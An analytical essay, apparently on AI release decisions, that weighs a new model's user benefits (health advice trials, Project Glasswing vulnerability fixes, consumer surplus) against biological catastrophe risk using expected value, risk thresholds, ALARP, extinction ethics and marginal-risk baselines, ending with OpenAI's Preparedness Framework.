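Answering health questions is among the most valuable everyday uses of AI, but a trial with members of the public found no benefit. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. The AI models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Novices in the biology trials had similar trouble getting everything the models could offer. A higher score may therefore not make a model more helpful to its users, whether their aims are beneficial or harmful.

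All of these studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. For a release decision, the control group should have the previous model, which would usually make the effects smaller.

The effects of AI on whole companies are harder to detect. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from February 2026, more than 80% of about 6,000 senior executives in four countries reported no change in productivity over the previous three years, although most of their firms had adopted AI. One reason may be that AI still assists with only a small part of most people's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that it supports 1% to 7% of working hours. People also need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, so some benefits of releasing a model may arrive only after the next model has replaced it.

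Economists' forecasts of how much AI will raise national productivity differ by a factor of about twenty. According to the review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a model by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, implies that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 0.66% over ten years. In a talk, Collis compared a similar figure from Acemoglu with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year. The economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that revised American data were starting to show gains from AI. Even if Imas is right, no national figure can isolate the effect of one release. Collis also points out that these statistics measure production, not welfare. For example, a free chatbot that explains a doctor's note helps the patient without raising GDP.

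### Uses in health and science that Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* collects the company's own evidence of what its products do for the world. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with public benefit, according to its *Public Benefit Report* page. The examples below come from the foreword by Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

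The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to respond to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Amodei, the office now produces its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a full day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. According to the dashboards, health workers attended only 1,762 births, although over 6,000 women had visited the clinics during pregnancy. The team is investigating the gap, which could reflect missing records as well as missing care. In the laboratory, Claude designed protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. This is an early step in making many drugs, and Amodei writes that it usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target.

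These are a developer's accounts of its own product, and they describe hours saved and problems noticed. A faster Ebola report helps patients only if someone acts sooner because of it, and a protein that binds its target is still years away from being a medicine. Amodei doesn't compare Claude with its earlier versions. An older model might have been able to build the same dashboards, which would make them a benefit of AI in general rather than of a recent release.

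### Finding software flaws and repairing them

In cybersecurity, the skill that raises a model's danger score also has a direct defensive use. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, and built an attack that would let someone forge security certificates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used these certificates to host a convincing fake bank website. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

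This work was part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give selected companies and software projects access to Mythos Preview. According to Amodei's foreword, defenders using Claude have found more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity flaws in widely used software. Finding a flaw protects users only if someone repairs it, so the number of repairs matters more, but there is no public count of repairs for all 33,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the project's work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it.

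For the open-source part, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. It gave these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That was up from 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Dividing the 629 patches by 33,000 would be wrong, because the dashboard covers flaws of every severity in open-source software alone, whereas the 33,000 are all supposedly serious and include flaws in other software.

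*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 repairs and calls the record damning. That lower number comes from the status column of Anthropic's ledger. Cornelißen explains that the count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, so it is the better estimate. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws.

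VulnCheck also objects that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time, which was the aim of the project.

The number of serious flaws also needs to be adjusted downward. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings that maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If Claude rated the 33,000 and overstated their severity to the same degree, maintainers would consider about 18,500 of them serious, which would still be a lot.

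Companies with large security teams seem to fix flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar claim by Anthropic about its own systems. Those issues may not be severe, and outsiders can't check the count.

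Unusually, the Firefox figure comes with a comparison between models. Using Mythos, Mozilla found ten times as many flaws as it had found in an older version of the browser with another Claude model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge. Mozilla's result is evidence against his denial, at least for earlier Claude models, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

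Unchecked reports create work for the people who receive them. Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. Careful checking helps but greatly reduces the number of reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

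An even better model would therefore add less to defence than its test scores suggest, unless it also helps people check and repair the flaws it finds. Delay is also risky, because others may discover the same flaws. In September, Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates, meaning flaws that someone else had found first. In November it listed about 1,670. Those other finders may have been well-meaning researchers, but an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws.

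Some defensive benefits don't require general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders and withheld it from the public, so the flaws those defenders found are evidence for giving defenders access. The only defensive benefit that general release would add is that everyone else could find and fix flaws in their own software.

### Costs of wide use

The surveys of consumer surplus leave out harms that everyday use causes to people other than the user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give digital addiction and the loss of expertise as examples. Their method can also count dependence as a benefit, since a student who can no longer write an essay without AI would demand more money to give it up. It can overstate gains when people use AI to compete, too. Each job applicant may need AI because the others have it, even if it improves nobody's chances.

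The effect on jobs could be the largest harm, but economists dispute how much AI has contributed to recent losses. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, cite Stanford researchers who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. A 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh found that conditions for entry-level workers in these occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ChatGPT may still have prolonged the decline. Anthropic concedes in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that AI "could also cause instability for many workers".

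When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. These fears suggest that a fuller account of a release's effects should measure job losses and dependence, although the survey did not measure actual harm.

The comparison with the old model applies to harms as well. A student may have stopped writing essays unaided while using the old version, and withholding the new one won't restore the habit. A developer should count only the jobs, skills and hours lost to the new version beyond those already lost to the old one. It would be inconsistent to count only the benefits a release adds but all the harm that AI does.

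### The example in dollars

Suppose the new version of the assistant is worth an average of $5 a month more to each user than the old one. Then 50 million users gain $250 million a month, or $3 billion a year.

The $5 is a made-up figure. Going by the surveys, it is 4% of the average value that American users put on all their AI tools, and 44% of the median. A typical user is unlikely to find the new version that much better at drafting letters, so most of the $3 billion would probably go to the minority who use the assistant heavily. If the true average were $1, the gain would be $600 million a year.

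The figure also leaves out effects on people who don't use the assistant. If the new version added $1 a month per user in costs to these people, the net gain would fall from $3 billion to $2.4 billion a year. Benefits to them, such as repaired software or better medical care, would raise it.

Users would lose a full year's gain only if the developer withheld the new version for a year. If the developer delayed it by three months to improve the biology filters, users would lose $750 million, not counting any effect on non-users.

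## Ways of comparing benefits with catastrophic risk

In the invented example, a year's use of the new version would be worth about $3 billion to users and would add about 0.001 expected biological catastrophes before safeguards. The developer could convert both into dollars and release the model if the benefit is larger, or it could refuse to add more than a fixed amount of risk, whatever the benefit. Many safety regulators combine these approaches. They set a limit, require companies to reduce risk as far below it as is reasonably practicable, and accept the remaining risk if the activity's benefits justify it.

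### Maximising expected net benefit

Under the expected-value rule, a developer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

Suppose a biological catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm, with deaths converted into dollars. The world can already expect 0.01 catastrophes a year, so the expected harm without the new version is $10 billion a year. An uplift of U adds $10 billion × (U − 1). The break-even uplift, at which the added expected harm equals the added benefit, is therefore

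1 + benefit ÷ (N × p × H) = 1 + $3 billion ÷ $10 billion = 1.3.

If a catastrophe does $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm without the new version is $100 billion a year, and the break-even uplift falls to 1.03.

The rise in the test score from 40% to 46% was compatible with an uplift of about 1.03, 1.1 or 2, depending on how the tested skill fits into an attack. The net benefit for a year would be:

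| Uplift | Added catastrophes a year | Net benefit at $1 trillion each | Net benefit at $10 trillion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.0003 | +$2.7 billion | $0 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | +$2 billion | −$7 billion |
| 2 | 0.01 | −$7 billion | −$97 billion |

The developer can't tell from its test which row applies, and nobody knows which column does. If it thinks $1 trillion and $10 trillion are equally likely, it should use the average, $5.5 trillion. At an uplift of 1.1, the release then has an expected loss of $2.5 billion, even though there is a 50% chance that it would be worthwhile. Averaging gives the worst plausible figures much more weight than the typical ones.

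The benefit is uncertain too. If users gain $1 a month each instead of $5, the break-even uplifts fall to 1.06 and 1.006. No uplift trial so far could detect effects that small.

The figure of 0.01 catastrophes a year is no more certain, and history does little to narrow it. At that rate, the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is about 60%. A clean record would therefore be unsurprising at either 0.01 or 0.0001 a year, but the break-even uplift at $1 trillion is 1.3 at the higher rate and 31 at the lower. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a reason to favour low figures. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Few people with the skill seem to want to use it this way. However,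 this record covers people who chose to study biology, and AI might give the skill to others.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates risk from an assumed increase in capability. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

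Dividing these totals by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths and $12 trillion in damage per epidemic. With that damage and a starting rate of 0.15%, the break-even uplift for the release in the example is about 1.17. The scenario's uplift is 6.7, so a single release that did all this would fail by a wide margin. But AI as a whole might pass. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate from surveys that American consumers alone gain $172 billion a year from AI tools, which exceeds the expected damage of about $100 billion a year. Someone who strictly followed the expected-value rule would have to accept 12,000 more expected deaths a year in exchange for better chatbots, if there were no safer way to get them. Many people would refuse, which is one motive for an absolute limit.

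### Anthropic's odds for novel biological weapons

Developers rarely publish probabilities of this kind. Anthropic did so in a Risk Report that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to 14 August 2026. The estimate covers well-resourced groups that design a new pathogen, not novices who copy a known one. In its February report, Anthropic had described three events that would all have to happen: someone makes a serious attempt, the attempt succeeds, and someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident. It called each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely, but gave no figures.

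Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) relays the figures in the August version. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt for each threat actor, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade of use after a success. Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one actor. The reported totals are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit if Anthropic counted about ten such actors.

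The upper total, 1 in 50 per decade, is 0.2% a year. The range is wide enough to support almost any decision about a release. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, and it estimates that even a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Together, these imply damage of at least $100 trillion per event. If the odds applied before the release in the example, the break-even uplift would be 1.015 at the highest odds and 7 at the lowest.

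Mowshowitz distrusts the form of the argument, because a writer can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. This argument has only three steps, and Anthropic cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist, so the "attempt" step may be happening now. He thinks 1% to 10% is low for large states, given their record. He also asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind and how often each could try.

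His strongest objection is that the steps depend on one another. The chance of success depends on how much help AI provides, and a government that expects to succeed is more likely to try. If a better model doubles the chance of success and this doubles the number of attempts, the total risk rises fourfold. Someone who assumes the number of attempts stays fixed would expect the risk only to double.

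Mowshowitz considers 5% to 20% per decade far too low for use, especially accidental use. He also objects to treating the top of the range as the cautious choice, because the whole model could be wrong. Suppose Anthropic is 90% confident in its upper figure of 2% per decade, but sees a 10% chance that it has missed something and the true risk is 20%. The average is then 3.8%, nearly double the upper figure. He also warns that people can look back only from a world that survived, so a record without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This matters less here than it would for extinction, because most people would survive even a pandemic ten times worse than COVID-19.

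The best reply is that Anthropic's upper figure already combines the highest values from all three steps, so it is a conservative estimate if the ranges are sound. Mowshowitz does not offer his own step-by-step estimate. He agrees that a catastrophe is unlikely if only a few groups count as well resourced, but he thinks even a 2% risk per decade is high enough to make it a priority.

More testing wouldn't settle the matter quickly, because judgments about what a model adds also rest on little evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's later conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. According to the review, Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts for the tests that mattered most, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

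### An absolute limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries limit risk and what AI developers could borrow from them. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, not on a model's abilities. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

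A risk limit has some advantages over case-by-case balancing. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. Limits also help a developer treat different dangers consistently. If it states its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it tolerates far more risk in one domain than in the other, a comparison that capability thresholds don't allow.

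Choosing the limit is difficult. Regulators usually copy one another, look at the risks people accept in daily life, or compare costs and benefits. They often set separate limits for individual risk and for accidents that kill many people at once. For individuals, many use a limit of one death per million people a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000.

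In the example, whether the release is acceptable depends on which of the two kinds of limit is used. The bioterrorism report's conversion rate is about $8.3 million per death, so a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm corresponds to about 120,000 deaths. An additional 0.001 catastrophes a year therefore means 120 expected deaths a year. For each of the world's eight billion people, the added yearly risk is about 1.5 in 100 million, far below the usual individual limit. But Koessler and colleagues report that, for the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators consider a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths unacceptable. The release would exceed that limit because it would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of about 120,000 deaths.

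Some regulators go further and set disproportionately strict limits on large accidents. The Dutch limit for nuclear power allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The allowed probability falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold, whereas a regulator who cared only about expected deaths would lower it tenfold. One argument for the stricter rule is that a huge disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing harm that a count of direct deaths leaves out. But the rule can also increase total deaths, because a regulator who follows it might reject a technology with a tiny chance of a large accident in favour of one that kills more people in small accidents. A developer concerned about overwhelmed hospitals can include the extra deaths in its estimate of harm instead of adding a separate penalty for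 size.

A company can also easily satisfy a limit by dividing up the risk. If each release may add up to 0.001 catastrophes a year, ten releases can add 0.01 without breaking the rule. The same happens if the company applies the limit separately to viruses, bacteria and toxins. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI developer would need a similar combined limit for all the models it offers. Koessler and colleagues point out that measuring risk over twelve months would suit the business calendar, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year limit could leave out the main danger.

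Developers still have to estimate risk when there is a limit, and the limit gives them a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one can adjust a guess to reach the desired total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety, since estimates for rare events may yield a broad range instead of a clear line. With a limit of 0.001 and a tenfold margin, the developer would need an estimate below 0.0001. The release in the example would fail, and so would most releases with any measurable biological uplift. Raman and colleagues accept that drawback because they want limits that are "good, not perfect" and would rather err on the side of safety.

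The most basic objection is that benefits no longer affect release decisions once the limit is set. A trivial upgrade may be released because its risk is just below the limit, while a model that would save many lives may be held back because its risk is slightly above it. Supporters can answer that benefits were considered when the limit was chosen. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a limit should always consider the benefits of the activity, even if those who later apply it should not. But a limit that suited the chatbots of 2024 might be much too strict for a model that designs medicines, or too lax for one that mainly writes advertisements.

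### A limit, then reduction, then balancing

Britain's nuclear safety rules set two limits on the yearly risk of death for a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it removes. The ALARP principle comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set out the two-limit "tolerability of risk" approach for nuclear power stations in 1992. American aerospace and international shipping now use versions of this approach.

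An AI developer could apply the method in three stages. It would stop if the estimated risk were above the upper limit. Below that limit, it would add safeguards until the next one would cost far too much for the amount it reduced the risk. It would then release the model only if the benefits outweighed the risk that remained.

The second stage leads to different decisions than the expected-value rule does. Suppose a catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm, the new version has an uplift of 1.1, and a competing product will make it obsolete in a year. The developer could spend three months on better biology filters that would halve the added risk. The delay would cost users $750 million. It would reduce expected harm from $1 billion to $375 million, because the model would be half as dangerous and in use for nine months instead of twelve. Under the expected-value rule, the developer should release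 now, because waiting costs $750 million and avoids $625 million of expected harm. Under ALARP it should wait, because a cost 1.2 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

How large the ratio must be is a matter of judgment, and critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call ALARP vague, overcautious and bad for innovation. A strict regulator could demand one delay after another, each doing slightly more harm than the added safety justified, until users had lost most of the model's value. The argument in favour is that the company probably underestimates the danger, and requiring it to do somewhat more to reduce risk than its own estimates justify corrects for that bias.

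This stage also depends less on numbers nobody knows. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, a filter that costs $10 million and halves the added risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it would be worth buying even if the true risk were fifty times lower than the estimate. A developer can therefore make many decisions about safeguards without first settling how often catastrophes happen. But the final decision about a release will still depend on guesses about such numbers when its benefits and remaining risks are close.

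In its February report, Anthropic considered extending its biology filters, which targeted known weapons, to everything that might help an expert team design a new one. It concluded that this could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and that it was not clear whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society. This is the expected-value test. ALARP would have made it harder to justify leaving the filters as they were, because Anthropic would have had to show that the harm to research was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Anthropic did not yet have to decide, because it judged at the time that its models were too weak to add much to this risk.

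Koessler and colleagues recommend a more modest use of risk limits because they don't trust current risk estimates enough to base release decisions on them. A company would choose a limit, map the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and work out which ability would push the risk past the limit. That ability would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on tests for it. In the example, a limit of 0.0005 added catastrophes a year corresponds to an uplift of 1.05. The developer would still have to find the test score that matches this uplift, which current evidence doesn't allow. But it could do this work months before a launch, with outside experts and without a finished product waiting.

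### Extinction and economic growth

All the calculations so far assume that the world recovers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the case in which it does not. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He argues that Altman had even more reason for restraint, because nobody knew the probability of disaster, eight billion lives were at stake, and almost none of those people had given permission.

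Five minutes is a poor stand-in for the benefits of AI, though, as Häggström partly concedes. If a passenger in the taxi were having a heart attack, the jump might be reasonable. The analogy shows that a small convenience can't justify a large risk of death, but it doesn't show how to weigh a very small risk against a large benefit.

He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product. If each death is valued at $8.3 million, the release in the example would break even at an extinction risk of about 1 in 22 million. No developer can distinguish a risk that small from zero or from 1 in a million.

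Häggström himself doubts that such sums should settle the question. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, in which even a slim chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice, and decision theorists disagree about whether it is valid. Including future generations makes the problem worse. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, a one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion expected deaths. With his larger estimates, even the risk of starting a global catastrophe by crossing the street would be unacceptable. Häggström therefore leaves future people out of his case. He thinks the present danger is high enough without them, since he puts the risk from continued AI development in double-digit percentages. He wants developers to prove before each release that the risk from their own work is small.

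No test can show that a risk is below 1 in 22 million, so a developer held to that standard could not release any model, even one that helps defend against attacks or pandemics. A less strict standard would again require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2%, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter", because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help people survive them. Häggström warns against applying this threshold to each product. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could add only about 0.06%. The independence assumption overstates the problem somewhat. If the danger depends mainly on a single unknown, such as whether current methods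 keep AI systems under control, a series of safe releases is evidence that the next one is safe. But that evidence is weaker if later models are much more capable than earlier ones.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, approached the same trade through growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asked how long a society should run an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. He assumed that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. In one version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. Another year of growth then always adds 0.1 units of well-being, while the expected loss is 1% of everything people have, a total that keeps growing. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

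0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1 × T), so T = 40 years.

By then incomes are about 55 times higher, and the chance that humanity has died out is about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, the best time to stop is after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%. Both versions assume the same growth rate and yearly risk of extinction. The best stopping time differs so much because it depends on how much very rich people would gain from becoming richer, which no one has observed at 55 times today's income.

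Jones also considered an AI that lengthens lives. People may reasonably accept more risk in this case, because the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life. Someone with 40 years left, who would have 50 with AI, gains on average as long as the chance of extinction is below 20%. This is the best reply to Häggström's taxi, since people also die sooner if the technology is refused. But the calculation leaves out people not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct and would gain nothing from longer lives today.

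His model fits the choice of whether to develop AI at all much better than the choice of whether to release one assistant, because a slightly better assistant won't raise growth to 10% a year or add ten years to anyone's life.

### Consent and unequal exposure

Even if a release's total benefit exceeds its total harm, the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. The developer's customers and shareholders gain from a release, while a pandemic caused with the model's help would also kill people who have never used a computer. In medicine, a doctor needs a patient's consent for a dangerous procedure, even if it would benefit other patients.

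Häggström finds this standard attractive but unworkable for technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one objector could stop any large project. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when people can't opt out. Häggström proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says nothing like this has happened.

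Voters almost never approve individual products, and few people think each new car model or vaccine needs a referendum. They elect governments that set safety rules, and a release that complies with those rules has a weak form of consent. This argument works better for cars, whose risks regulators can measure, than for AI models. It also works only within a country, because an election in the United States can't give consent for people in Kenya, who would also be exposed to a pathogen made with a model's help.

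The individual limit is a partial remedy because it protects each person however much everyone else gains. Regulators can also set stricter limits for more vulnerable people. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the risk falls on schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer could likewise estimate the risk to people in countries with weak health systems, instead of averaging it over the world. In the example, the risk in such a country would have to be nearly 70 times the average of 1.5 in 100 million to exceed the usual limit of one in a million.

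People who would benefit from a release have not agreed to go without it, either. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks questions about toxins will sometimes block work on medicines. The patients who need those medicines may live in poor countries and may never have used the product. Because they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack, they are easy to leave out of the comparison.

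Many people, including some philosophers, consider causing a death worse than failing to prevent one. On that view, a developer should require more than one life saved for each expected death. Even if one were enough, the developer in the example would need evidence it doesn't have. To offset 120 expected deaths, the new version would have to prevent about one death a year for every 420,000 users, beyond what the old version prevents. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of harm and killed ten times as many people, the new version would have to prevent about one death a year for every 42,000 users. A model that helps doctors catch errors might achieve that. But the developer can't assume it will, because in the British trial of health advice, people who used AI did no better than those who relied on their usual sources.

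## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, regardless of what other models exist. Its marginal risk is the risk its release adds relative to a stated baseline, such as web search or a rival's model. In the invented example, the new version adds 0.001 expected biological catastrophes a year relative to the developer's old version. A different baseline could make the same model look much more dangerous or entirely safe.

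### Five baselines for one model

This example keeps the earlier figures of ten serious attempts a year and a 0.11% chance of success with the new version. The table shows how much risk the new version adds, depending on the best tool attackers would otherwise have. The success rates are invented.

| Attackers' best alternative | Success rate with it | Uplift from the new version | Added catastrophes a year |
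|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021, before modern chatbots | 0.04% | 2.75 | 0.007 |
| Web search in 2026 | 0.05% | 2.2 | 0.006 |
| The best open-weight model | 0.08% | 1.38 | 0.003 |
| The developer's last model | 0.10% | 1.1 | 0.001 |
| An equally capable rival model | 0.11% | 1 | 0 |

A government planning its pandemic defences would want the first row, because it shows how much danger AI has added since 2021. A developer deciding whether to release this version next week needs to know what attackers would use without it. If all five alternatives exist, attackers would use the rival's model, so the release adds no danger.

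An existing alternative reduces a new model's marginal risk only if attackers can really use it. A rival's hosted model may have filters and account checks, so the developer should compare what an attacker could get from each model despite its safeguards. The rival could also tighten its filters or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a more stable baseline because nobody can recall it. Web search is a less stable baseline than it used to be. Search engines often show an AI-written answer above the links, so people in a trial who have "only the internet" may be using AI too.

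The developer's own previous model is an odd baseline, because the developer created that model's risk and could still remove it. In the table, the previous model adds 0.002 catastrophes a year compared with the best open-weight model. The developer remains responsible for that added risk even if the new model adds only 0.001 more.

If the rival's model won't arrive for another six months, the release adds risk only until then. At 0.001 expected catastrophes a year, that comes to 0.0005 expected catastrophes.

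The developer should also measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If attackers can switch to the rival's model, other users can too, and the American survey of AI users suggested that the average user finds it easy to substitute one assistant for another. Measured this way, most of the $3 billion a year in benefits would disappear along with the risk. A developer can make almost any release look worthwhile by comparing its risks with those of rival models but its benefits with a world without AI.

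### The 2024 debate on open models

Marginal risk became a common term in AI policy during a dispute over open weights. Some researchers had warned that published models could help terrorists make biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied that such warnings often did not compare the models with existing sources of information. Showing that a model will give dangerous information is weak evidence of added risk if the same information is already on the internet.

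Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues thought the ability of open models to find software flaws added little risk at the time, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They thought open image generators had clearly made fake sexual images of real people a bigger problem. For most threats, they found too little research to tell how much risk open models added.

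The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It considered both the risks and the benefits that open models add compared with closed models and other technology. It concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights, but it didn't rule out later restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

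In both cases, developers were free to publish weights because evidence was lacking and the burden of proof was not on them. If they had needed to show beforehand that the marginal risk was small, the same lack of evidence would have prevented release.

Companies later used the idea of marginal risk for a different purpose. Kapoor et al. and the NTIA were assessing a whole class of models, and neither had a product to launch. A developer that compares its own model with a competitor's is deciding how much protection it must provide, and it benefits commercially if it decides that less is needed.

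### When OpenAI may adjust its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it helps novices create a known threat meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. For AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for novel weapons, and gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that exceeds a fixed baseline still counts as dangerous even if rival models are equally capable.

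OpenAI uses a moving baseline when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, takes account of the risk that other developers' models already pose. A further provision covers a rival that develops or releases a model with High or "Critical" capability, the level above High, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it does all of the following:

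- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
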